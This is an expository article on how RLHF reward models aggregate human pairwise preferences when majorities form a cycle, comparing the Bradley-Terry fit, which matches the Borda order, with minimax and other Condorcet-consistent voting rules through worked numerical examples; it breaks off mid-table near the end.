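# Minimax or Bradley-Terry: how to aggregate human preferences between model outputs when majorities form a cycle

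## How pairwise judgments become a reward, and what a majority cycle is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. After pretraining on huge amounts of text, a model can do little more than continue the text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a base version of Llama 3.1 completing a sentence about the American president in 2006. It gives the right name, then adds stray facts about governors, online gambling law and the calendar. Later training stages teach the model to answer a question and stop. RLHF is the stage for training qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tone or the right amount of detail.

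It is now only part of that later training. Developers use a separate reinforcement learning method for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and language models now supply many of the judgments that people used to. But to train a model to give responses that people would prefer, developers still need a way to combine many separate opinions into one training signal.

The standard recipe has three steps. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between responses and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get high numbers. Disagreement between people enters at the second step, and the third step amplifies its effect on the reward model.

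### Fitting a reward to comparisons

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Lambert notes that developers then commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won. The judgment is relative, so the annotator still picks one when both responses are wrong or both are fine.

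*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, is the classic case. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses at a time, then split each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The comparison data covered 33,000 prompts. Although the contractors had all passed the same screening test, they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

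That disagreement could be noise, meaning that one response is better and annotators sometimes get it wrong, or it could arise because people want different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that in the second case, fitting a reward involves more than estimation, because it also decides whose view prevails, as a voting rule does.

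The usual tool for the fit is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

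In practice r is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that puts out a single number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores under which the observed choices were most probable. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training makes small) is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. So the comparisons that the current scores predict badly change the scores most.

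Suppose the data cover only one pair of outputs, A and B, and 80 of 100 annotators prefer A. The total loss is then smallest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(80/20), or about 1.39. At that gap the Bradley-Terry formula gives exactly 80%, so a single pair can be fitted exactly.

Real data are much sparser than a full table of 100 opinions on every pair. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) observes that each comparison usually has at most one annotator. Nearly all possible responses to a prompt go unjudged, so the reward model has to generalise from some prompts and responses to others. The full table is still a useful idealisation because it separates the question of how to combine opinions from the question of how to estimate them.

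### Training toward high scores

Developers then use the reward model to score the language model's responses, and shift the language model's probabilities toward the responses that score well. They also penalize it for moving away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues write the usual objective as the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's. A larger β makes the penalty weaker.

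If training reaches the ideal solution of that objective, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × r). An 80 to 20 split between A and B gives a score gap of 1.39, so training multiplies the odds of A against B by 4 at β = 1 and by about a million at β = 10. Even a 52 to 48 split, a gap of only 0.08, more than doubles the odds at β = 10, so a small error in the scores can become a large one in what the model writes.

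### What a single score cannot express

Three responses form three pairs but have only two independent score gaps. The gap r(A) − r(C) is the sum of r(A) − r(B) and r(B) − r(C), so once the data have fixed those two, the third can't be adjusted to match annotators' judgments of A and C. If 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that 94% prefer A to C, but the true figure might be 70%. Xiao and colleagues note that, for this reason, even preferences with a clear order can fail to fit the model.

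A mismatch of that kind distorts only the strength of a preference. A more serious limit is on the order of preferences. Because scores are real numbers, they are transitive: if r(A) is above r(B) and r(B) is above r(C), then r(A) is above r(C). This holds however large the reward model is and however much data it has, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains for the Bradley-Terry case. Suppose most annotators prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. To reproduce all three majorities, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

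A learned function can avoid this limit by taking two responses at once and returning a number for the pair. The General Preference Model, the starting point for *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, works this way. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of its output, and the outputs don't have to fit a single ranking. Such a function can represent a cycle, but it doesn't determine which response to produce.

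### Majorities, margins and Condorcet's paradox

Voting theorists have studied the same problem since the eighteenth century, with candidates in place of responses and voters in place of annotators. This section uses four of their terms.

The margin of A over B is the share of annotators who prefer A to B, minus the share who prefer B to A. If 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B, the margin is 60 percentage points. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, use head counts instead of shares, which is equivalent when everyone judges every pair.

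A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses all of its head-to-head votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. The Condorcet winner wins its three contests 13 to 8, 11 to 10 and 14 to 7, although only six voters rank that candidate first. The candidate with the most first-place votes, eight, is the Condorcet loser, losing all three contests 13 to 8.

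A majority cycle is a set of responses in which each loses to another by majority, as in A over B, B over C, C over A. When the cycle takes in every response, there is no Condorcet winner. The discovery belongs to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives, three equal groups hold three different rankings. Three annotators are enough:

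| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

The first and third annotators prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, and each consists of a different pair of people. Together the majorities form a cycle, even though every annotator in the table ranks the three responses consistently from best to worst.

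One person's choices can also form a cycle, which is different from a majority cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. When two applicants' scores differ by less than three points, the employer picks the more experienced one. If each of three applicants scores two points higher than the one before but has somewhat less experience, the employer picks the first over the second and the second over the third, but the third over the first, because their scores differ by four points. An annotator who puts accuracy first, but decides by clarity when the difference in accuracy is small, could do the same with three responses.

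Tversky looked for such people by offering students gambles in which the prize fell slightly as the chance of winning rose slightly. He expected them to choose by the prize when two gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. Of 18 students, he kept the eight whose first answers suggested that pattern and had them judge every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight had cyclic preferences, where a student is taken to prefer the gamble they chose more than half the time.

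That way of counting can produce a cycle even when the person choosing has a consistent order of preference on every occasion. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic adviser who meets a student three days a week. Each time, she is offered two places and picks the one nearer to that day's classroom. Over the term she chooses the alumni centre over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times in three. On any given day, though, she ranks the places by distance, and her three classrooms give three different rankings, like those of Condorcet's three voters. The paper also reanalyses Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies, and finds much of the data consistent with preferences that are transitive on each occasion but change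 between occasions.

Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So if every choice comes from some consistent ranking, the three shares can add up to at most 200%. The adviser's shares total exactly 200%. A second adviser in the story chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time, for a total of 210%. No mixture of consistent rankings could have produced those figures, even though they contain no majority cycle.

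Research on RLHF tends to list preference cycles and disagreement between annotators side by side without connecting them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons, which is Tversky's mechanism, and treats disagreement between annotators as a separate problem. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also raises cycles first and variation between annotators afterwards. Condorcet's table shows that variation between annotators can produce a cycle by itself. The source of a cycle affects how to handle it, because a cycle in one person's preferences may be a mistake that the person would correct on reflection, while a cycle among consistent people involves no individual error to fix.

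### A hundred annotators and three responses

The following example has no inconsistent individuals in it. One hundred annotators each rank three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt.

| Annotators | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | A | B | C |
| 13 | A | C | B |
| 20 | B | C | A |
| 35 | C | A | B |

Each entry in the pairwise table is the number of annotators who rank the response on the left above the response at the top.

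| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 80 | 45 |
| **B** | 20 | – | 52 |
| **C** | 55 | 48 | – |

The entries follow from the rankings. The groups of 32, 13 and 35 put A above B, for a total of 80. The groups of 32 and 20 put B above C, for a total of 52. The groups of 20 and 35 put C above A, for a total of 55. The majorities form a cycle in which A beats B by 60 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 10.

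No set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces this table. The three score gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Matching the three splits would require gaps of 1.39, 0.08 and 0.20, which add up to 1.67. Fitting the model still produces three scores, but they must contradict at least one of the majorities.

The pairwise table also contains less information than the rankings. Suppose that 45 annotators ranked A over B over C, 7 ranked B over C over A, 35 ranked C over A over B, and 13 ranked C over B over A. The table would be the same, but C would have the most first places, with 48, instead of A, with 45. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey use only the pairwise shares, so they could not distinguish these two populations.

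Schwartz, in *Cycles and Social Choice*, describes the practical problem with a cycle as instability, meaning that whatever the group chooses, some majority would prefer something else. If training favours A, 55 of the 100 annotators would prefer C. If it favours C, 52 would prefer B, and if it favours B, 80 would prefer A. Which response, if any, should training favour?

There are four main ways to handle a majority cycle. The first is to keep the Bradley-Terry fit and train toward the response with the highest score, which under ideal conditions is the response with the largest average share of support against the others. The second is to apply a rule such as minimax to the majorities themselves. Minimax picks the response whose largest defeat is smallest. The third is to give up on a single winner and train the model to produce a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average.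 This is the aim of Nash learning, a family of methods that treat training as a game between two players. The fourth is to keep several separate rewards, for instance one for each group of like-minded annotators.

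## The case for keeping the Bradley-Terry fit

Any rule that ranks the responses must overrule at least one majority in a cycle, so overruling one is not in itself a reason to drop the Bradley-Terry fit. The fit should be judged by which majorities it overrules and why, and here it has a clear rationale. Under ideal conditions, it ranks responses by their average support, known as the Borda score after Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet who proposed it as a way to run elections.

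### Why the fit ranks responses by average support

The proof takes a few lines of calculus. Take one prompt with n responses, suppose that developers know the annotators' preferences for every pair, and let each response have any score at all. Write p(i, j) for the share of annotators who prefer response i to response j, so that p(i, j) + p(j, i) = 1. If all pairs count equally, the loss is the sum over pairs of

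−p(i, j) log σ(r(i) − r(j)) − p(j, i) log σ(r(j) − r(i)).

At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which equals σ(−z). So the pair i and j contributes this much to the derivative for r(i):

−p(i, j) [1 − σ(r(i) − r(j))] + p(j, i) σ(r(i) − r(j)) = σ(r(i) − r(j)) − p(i, j).

The right-hand side is the predicted share minus the actual share. Adding up these differences over all of i's opponents and setting the total to zero gives

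sum over j of p(i, j) = sum over j of σ(r(i) − r(j)).

The left side is i's Borda total, the sum of its support against each of the other n − 1 responses. Dividing it by n − 1 gives the Borda score. So the fit can be wrong about individual pairs, but each response's errors must sum to zero.

The sum on the right side of the equation for response i leaves out i itself. Adding the missing term, σ(0) = 1/2, to both sides makes the right side f(r(i)), where f(t) = the sum over all k of σ(t − r(k)) is the same function for every response. Every term of f increases with t, so f does too. One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda total.

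Halpern and colleagues trace the balancing condition to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently. Those early versions assumed that the choices really followed the Bradley-Terry formula, an assumption the proof above does not make. Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the version closest to their own. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) then applied the result to RLHF.

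The loss does not always have a minimum. If one response wins every comparison unanimously, raising its score always lowers the loss further. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which guarantees exactly one minimum. The penalty adds a term to f that also rises with the score, so the order is still the Borda order.

Second, "average support" means the average over whichever opponents the developers used. If they sample responses from a language model, common kinds of response appear in more comparisons and count for more in every response's average.

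### The fitted scores in the running example

In the example with a hundred annotators, A has 80% support against B and 45% against C, so its Borda total is 0.80 + 0.45 = 1.25. C's total is 0.55 + 0.48 = 1.03, and B's is 0.20 + 0.52 = 0.72. The fit must therefore rank A first, C second and B third. Solving the three balancing equations, with the scores set to average zero, gives about 0.34 for A, 0.04 for C and −0.39 for B.

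| Majority | Actual share | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 67.5% |
| B over C | 52% | 39.5% |
| C over A | 55% | 42.5% |

In the last row, the fit predicts that A beats C 57.5% of the time, but only 45% of annotators prefer A.

All three predictions are too low by the same 12.5 points. Each response appears in two of the three pairs, and its errors on those two must cancel, so an error on one pair forces an equal error on the next around the cycle. Subtracting 12.5 points from each majority reverses the two narrow ones but not the large one.

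The resulting order, A then C then B, agrees with only one of the three majorities, while A then B then C would have agreed with two. Anyone who thinks aggregation should respect as many majorities as possible will find this perverse, and it can have a large effect in training. Under the ideal solution of the training objective, the gap of 0.30 between A and C multiplies the odds of A against C by about 1.35 at β = 1 and by about 21 at β = 10, even though 55 of the 100 annotators prefer C to A.

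### Why accept the error?

One reason to keep the fit is that majorities differ in size. The 80 to 20 majority for A over B is strong evidence of what these annotators want, while the 52 to 48 majority for B over C is weak. If three annotators changed their minds about B and C, C would beat both A and B and become the Condorcet winner. The Borda totals would hardly move, with C rising to 1.06, B falling to 0.69, and A staying at 1.25. For C's total to overtake A's through their direct comparison alone, 12 annotators would have to switch. Whether this steadiness makes the fit better at finding the best response from noisy labels is a separate statistical question.

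A more ambitious defence comes from economics. Around 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four attractive conditions at once. The most demanding condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that this is too strong. People usually justify the condition as a way to stop a third candidate from splitting the vote, but it also rules out any evidence of how strongly people feel.

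In one of Maskin's examples, 45% of voters rank x over z over y, and the other 55% rank y over x over z. Borda puts x first. If the 45% move z to the bottom, Borda puts y first, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Arrow's condition forbids this switch, but Maskin thinks the switch is reasonable, because someone who places z between x and y probably sees a wider gap between them than someone who places the two side by side. He proves that the gap is wider on average for an observer who can't tell the options apart in advance.

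Maskin therefore relaxes Arrow's condition to let the group's ranking of x and y also depend on how many options each person places between them. He adds some milder requirements that nearly every rule in use satisfies, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike. Borda is the only rule that satisfies both the relaxed condition and these requirements.

One step in that proof applies to cycles. In Condorcet's table, equal groups rank A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Suppose a rule treats all people alike and all options alike, and it puts A above B. Renaming A as B, B as C, and C as A produces the same three rankings, held by different people. The rule must therefore also put B above C and, after another renaming, C above A. No ranking can do all three, so the rule has to declare a tie.

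On this view, a perfectly balanced cycle contains no evidence for any response over another, so the ranking should depend on the rest of the data. The Bradley-Terry fit works in much this way. It gives equal scores to the responses in a balanced cycle, and in the running example it subtracts the same amount from every majority.

The argument about strength of feeling applies less well to language models, because the number of responses that fall between x and y depends partly on what the developers sampled. If they sampled five paraphrases of z, a gap of five places is weak evidence of how strongly anyone prefers one response to the other.

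The fit also favours what Halpern and colleagues describe as breadth of acceptability. In the running example, 20 annotators rank A last, compared with 32 for C and 48 for B. Of the 55 who prefer C to A, 35 rank A second. A response that few people dislike is a sensible aim for a developer who has to serve everyone with one model.

The fit can't put a Condorcet loser first, either. Such a response has less than half the support in every comparison, so its Borda score is below 50%, while the scores of all the responses average 50%. This is an advantage over some simpler rules, such as choosing the response with the most first places. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, compare rules that award points for each place in a voter's ranking. They call one rule better than another if it selects the Condorcet loser in only some of the cases where the other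 does, and in no others. By that standard, Borda is better than every other rule in the family, and among the rest, none is better than another.

The remaining reasons for keeping the fit are practical. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response the model produces during training, including responses no annotator has seen. A reward model can score each response without a set of rivals to compare it with. The Borda order also carries through to the trained model. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal training, the probabilities of responses with higher Borda scores grow by larger factors. Finally, the penalised loss always has exactly one minimum, so the fit returns an answer whatever cycles the preferences contain.

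Sometimes that answer is a tie. When responses have equal scores, ideal training would keep their relative odds the same as in the starting model. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, doubt that real training would do this. They expect one of the tied responses to get a slightly higher reward by chance, and training to amplify the difference.

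### Missed Condorcet winners and bland responses

In Maskin's example, option y is the first choice of 55% of the voters and beats both of the others head to head, yet Borda ranks it second to x. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same pattern of preferences as evidence against the Bradley-Terry fit. In their version, two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue is the first choice of a majority and therefore the Condorcet winner. But everyone prefers red to green, which raises red's average, and the Borda totals are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. A Bradley-Terry fit to these preferences predicts that about 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. Without green, the fit would put blue first.

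So Maura-Rivero and colleagues see as a defect what Maskin defends as a merit of Borda. More calculation won't settle this, because the pairwise choices don't show how strongly people feel. Red looks like a fair compromise if the two people who put blue last, below even green, strongly dislike it, but if they only mildly prefer the other colours, the fit has gone against a majority without good reason.

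The same pattern explains the complaint that the fit produces bland models. Suppose a user asks for comments on an essay. Blue is a blunt critique, red is mild encouragement, and green is an unrequested summary of the essay. Most annotators prefer the blunt critique, and the rest rank it last. The fit ranks mild encouragement first because everybody prefers it to the summary. Halpern and colleagues report the classic criticism of Borda that an option with broad, lukewarm approval can beat one that some people love and others hate. A model trained on many such comparisons could become mildly encouraging everywhere, even if a majority wanted something sharper each time.

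Borda scores are also a rather crude measure of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the fit gives answers that mention it a lower score, even though the information matters a great deal to the few who need it. With only two responses, the Borda order is the majority's order, and the data contain no information about how much either side cares.

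Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no learning method can always rank responses by average benefit from comparisons alone if it doesn't know who made them. The fit does rank them this way when annotators differ only by something like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every response. In general, though, the Borda score averages each response's position in each annotator's ordering, so a response that would be a disaster for someone counts the same as one that merely comes last on that person's list. They see some protection in this, since a rule that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

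Pooling judgments made by different standards can produce a bad compromise. This is a good reason not to pool them, but it is hardly an argument for minimax, which would also have to strike some balance between the standards once they were pooled. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on a public dataset from Anthropic in which half of the comparisons are about which response is more helpful and half about which is less harmful. They then gave reward models pairs of responses to prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful response for 3.7% of the prompts, one trained only on the helpfulness data did so for 52.4%, and one trained on both did so for 25.1%.

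Annotators can also manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In the running example, 35 annotators rank C over A over B. If 25 of them claimed to prefer B to A, A's total would drop to 1.00 and B's would rise to 0.97, so C would win with its unchanged 1.03. But if all 35 did so, B, the response they like least, would win with 1.07. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the incentive to misreport as a real weakness of RLHF. To exploit it deliberately, however, annotators need a fair idea of how everyone else will answer, which they may not have if they see only a few responses at a time.

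### One label per pair, and majority-vote labels

Models trained with the Bradley-Terry fit work well even though the fit can pass over a majority's favourite. Xiao and colleagues argue that this is because developers rarely fit it to preference shares such as 80% or 55%. A second annotator for every pair would roughly double the cost of labelling, so Xiao and colleagues assume that each pair has exactly one label, which makes the observed share always 0 or 1.

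With zeros and ones in the balancing equation, a response's Borda total is the number of comparisons it wins, so the fit ranks responses by their majority wins, which is the Copeland rule. A Condorcet winner beats all n − 1 other responses, and each of those has at most n − 2 wins because it lost to the winner. The fit therefore puts a Condorcet winner first whenever the labels contain one. If the labels contain no cycle, the fit reproduces their whole order.

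Xiao and colleagues propose a method called Copeland RLHF for cases where several annotators judge each pair. It replaces their votes with a single label for the majority's choice, then fits Bradley-Terry as usual. When every annotator has a complete ranking, this method always ranks the Condorcet winner first if there is one, so an output that a majority ranks first always comes top. In the colours example, blue has two wins, red has one and green has none, so blue comes first. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects already reduce their labels to a majority vote, treating the remaining disagreement as noise.

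The proof has a small gap in the case that matters most, a response that wins every comparison. Its n − 1 predicted shares would have to add up to n − 1, but each is below 1, so no finite score will do. The penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues use fixes this, and the order by wins still holds. But the differences between scores depend heavily on how strong the penalty is, or on when the developers stop training.

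A bigger limitation is that the theorem is about the observed labels, which can be quite different from the population's preferences. In the running example, the hundred annotators have no Condorcet winner. But if a different annotator, picked at random, labels each pair, the three labels will have one about 73% of the time (A in 36% of cases, C in 26% and B in 10%). In the colours example, blue is the population's Condorcet winner. One random label per pair puts blue first 36% of the time, puts red first 40% of the time, and otherwise produces a cycle. So the fit can rank the labels' Condorcet winner first every time and still put red first more often than blue.

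If one person labels all the pairs for a prompt by ranking the responses, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, the labels contain no cycle, but the Condorcet winner is just that person's favourite.

Collecting a single label per pair may not keep a reward model away from the Borda order. A response's expected number of wins, over random choices of annotator, is its Borda total. A reward model learns from thousands of prompts, many of them similar. To the extent that it scores similar cases alike, the single labels should average out to roughly the share of annotators who prefer each response, and the fit should move back toward the Borda order. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of single-label fits "largely incidental", a by-product of tight labelling budgets, and recommend explicit majority-vote labels for developers who can afford several annotators per pair.

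Majority-vote labels remove the error in the colours example, but in the running example they leave the fit unable to rank the responses. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each response has one win and the fit gives all three the same score. The 80 to 20 majority for A over B counts the same as the 52 to 48 majority for B over C. In a larger set, results against responses outside the cycle might still separate its members.

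## The case for minimax and other rules that pick one winner

Majority-vote labels leave A, B and C tied in the running example because they discard the size of each majority. The minimax rule also works on majorities, but it uses their sizes.

### How minimax works

Write m(y, x) for the margin of response y over response x. The rule has three steps.

1. Compute the margin for every pair of responses.
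2. For each response x, find the largest m(y, x) among all its rivals y. This is x's worst defeat.
3. Choose the response whose worst defeat is smallest.

In symbols, the winner is the x that minimises max over y ≠ x of m(y, x). A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so its figure in step 2 is negative. Every other response has lost to the Condorcet winner and has a positive figure. Minimax is therefore Condorcet-consistent, meaning that it always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Paul Simpson proposed the rule in 1969, and Gerald Kramer came to it independently in 1977. (Some papers on language models use "minimax winner" for a lottery over responses, which is a different idea.)

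| Response | Loses to | Worst defeat | Annotators who would have to switch for it to beat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, 45 to 55 | 10 points | 6 |
| B | A, 20 to 80 | 60 points | 31 |
| C | B, 48 to 52 | 4 points | 3 |

Minimax picks C, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit puts A first. As the last column shows, C is the response closest to being a Condorcet winner.

The basic argument for minimax is that some majority will object to any winner of a cycle, and minimax makes the largest such majority as small as possible. The difference is small here, with 52 objectors to C and 55 to A. Minimax also gives A no credit for beating B by 80 to 20, which someone who cares about average support will consider the most informative result in the table.

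### Copeland, ranked pairs, Kemeny and Split Cycle

Several other Condorcet-consistent rules handle cycles. The Copeland rule, which counts majority wins, gives the same three-way tie as majority-vote labels.

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts A over B (60 points) and then C over A (10 points), but skips B over C (4 points) because that would complete the cycle. The resulting ranking is C, A, B.

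The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that agrees with the most individual pairwise votes. The hundred annotators cast 300 such votes, one per person for each of the three pairs. Kemeny also picks C, because the ranking C over A over B agrees with the most votes, 55 + 80 + 48 = 183. A over B over C agrees with 177, and the Bradley-Terry order, A over C over B, agrees with 173.

Holliday and Pacuit's rule, Split Cycle, discards the smallest majority in each cycle. A response wins if no remaining majority prefers another response to it. Here the rule discards the majority for B over C, so C wins.

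The rules agree here because each response in a three-way cycle has exactly one defeat, so the response with the smallest defeat also wins once the smallest majority is removed. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, note that ranked pairs, Kemeny and Split Cycle all match minimax on three alternatives, apart from some differences over ties. With four or more alternatives, the rules can pick different winners.

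*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known project in which more than 13,500 volunteers built a public dataset, with several people independently ranking the replies to the same message. The project treated merging those rankings as a voting problem and used ranked pairs to produce one consensus order for training preference models. A reward model trained on such an order gets no information about cycles, because ranked pairs has removed them, or about which contests were close, because the order doesn't include margins.

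### An argument from axioms

With only two options, majority rule has a strong theoretical basis. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively to support. The last condition means that if an option wins or ties, and a voter then switches to it, it is then the sole winner.

Holliday and Pacuit extend May's theorem to three alternatives by adding four axioms. In terms of annotators and responses, they are:

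- Positive involvement: a winning response still wins after another annotator joins who ranks it first.
- Near immunity to spoilers: suppose A is the only winner when B is absent, and a majority prefers A to B. Adding B can't stop A from winning unless B itself wins.
- Homogeneity: duplicating every annotator doesn't make a winner lose.
- Block preservation: adding six annotators, one for each possible ranking of three responses, doesn't make a winner lose.

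They prove that when there are two or three responses, any rule meeting these axioms and May's must choose from the minimax winners. Such rules may break ties differently, but ties become rare as the number of annotators grows.

The running example shows how the proof handles a cycle. Holliday and Pacuit first show that the axioms force a rule to choose a Condorcet winner when there is one. Suppose a rule picks A given the hundred annotators' rankings, and add five annotators who rank A over C over B. By positive involvement, A must still win. But C now beats A by 55 to 50 and B by 53 to 52, so C is the Condorcet winner and must win alone, a contradiction. If the rule picks B instead, add eleven annotators who rank B over A over C. B must still win, but A now beats B by 80 to 31 and C by 56 to 55, which is again a contradiction, so the rule must pick C.

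The Borda rule meets every axiom on the list except near immunity to spoilers. So with three responses, the choice between minimax and the Bradley-Terry order depends only on that axiom. In the colours example from the previous section, green is a spoiler in this sense because it loses to both blue and red, but its presence keeps blue from winning.

Maskin's defence of Borda is therefore a reason to reject the axiom, though a weaker one when developers choose which responses to sample.

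Under minimax, a losing response can still affect which response wins. In the running example, B would beat C if A were absent, but B loses when A is present. A doesn't count as a spoiler under the axiom because a majority prefers A to B. Holliday and Pacuit claim only that a response should not lose because of a rival that it beats and that doesn't win either. They leave open whether their axioms are the best ones to add to May's.

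The theorem also covers people who answer separate pairwise questions without giving a ranking, even if one person's answers form a cycle. This suits RLHF data, but when some pairs have more annotators than others, the larger defeat can depend on how defeats are measured. Suppose 10 people judge one pair and split 8 to 2, while 100 people judge another and split 55 to 45. The second defeat is larger in votes (a margin of 10 against 6), but the first is larger as a share of annotators (60 percentage points against 10). Counting votes gives more weight to the better-measured pair, but in RLHF the counts also depend on which pairs the developers chose to label most often.

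### An argument from simulations

The psychologist Richard Darlington defends minimax on different grounds. His paper *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (2018) simulates elections in which voters and candidates are random points on a plane, and each voter prefers the nearer of any two candidates. The plane's two dimensions stand for political issues, such as taxes and military spending.

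One study simulated 100,000 elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates each, and compared 13 rules by how close each rule's winner was to the average voter. Minimax came second and Borda seventh. Range voting, in which voters give each candidate a numerical rating, came first, but it had an unrealistic advantage because the simulated voters' ratings were exact distances.

Minimax's lead over Borda in this study is weak evidence about cycles. Black's rule, which came third, picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, so it can differ from minimax only when there is no Condorcet winner. Minimax did better than Black's rule in 317 elections and worse in 252, so nearly all of its advantage over Borda came from elections that had a Condorcet winner.

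A second study used only elections with no Condorcet winner, this time with 75 voters. After each rule had picked its winner, Darlington moved every voter a tiny random distance and held the election again, repeating this up to five times until a Condorcet winner appeared. He then checked which rules had picked that candidate in the original election.

| Rule | Picked the later Condorcet winner |
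|---|---|
| Minimax | 73.0% |
| Schulze | 68.0% |
| Black (here the same as Borda) | 47.9% |
| Copeland | 2.1% |

Copeland did badly because it produced a tie 97.6% of the time. The Schulze rule and ranked pairs both resolve cycles by the size of the majorities, and both agree with minimax when there are three candidates.

The gap between minimax and Borda is large, but the test's design favours minimax. When voters move only slightly, the candidate most likely to become the Condorcet winner is usually the one who needs the fewest votes to change, and minimax picks that candidate. The test also excluded about two-thirds of the elections because no Condorcet winner had appeared after five moves. Darlington reports that minimax also did best in another version, which kept moving the voters until a Condorcet winner appeared.

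In three more studies, Darlington began with a true Condorcet winner and then hid it by adding errors to voters' perceptions, sampling a small electorate, or skewing the distribution of opinion. Minimax and Schulze gave equally good answers in well over 90% of the elections. When only one of them found the true winner, it was minimax 76% to 82% of the time.

All these simulations leave out differences in quality that everyone would recognise. Darlington excluded them because they make cycles rarer and he wanted to study cycles. He also notes that Borda and Kemeny were designed with such differences in mind. Annotators who compare two answers to a factual question often judge them by a shared standard of quality. The simulations therefore omit a kind of disagreement that is common in RLHF and that Borda may handle better.

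The running example gives some reason to doubt Darlington's further argument that minimax is hard to manipulate because voters would need to know almost exactly how everyone else will vote. If four of the thirteen annotators who rank A over C over B claim to prefer B to C, B's majority over C grows to 56 to 44, C's worst defeat rises to 12 points, and A wins. A also wins if all thirteen do this, so they risk nothing if more than four join in. The Borda manipulation described earlier needed far more people and could backfire. The thirteen would still need to know that there was a cycle and roughly how close it was.

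### A winner that loses every comparison

With four or more responses, minimax can select a Condorcet loser. Suppose 300 annotators judge A, B, C and D as follows.

| Annotators | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
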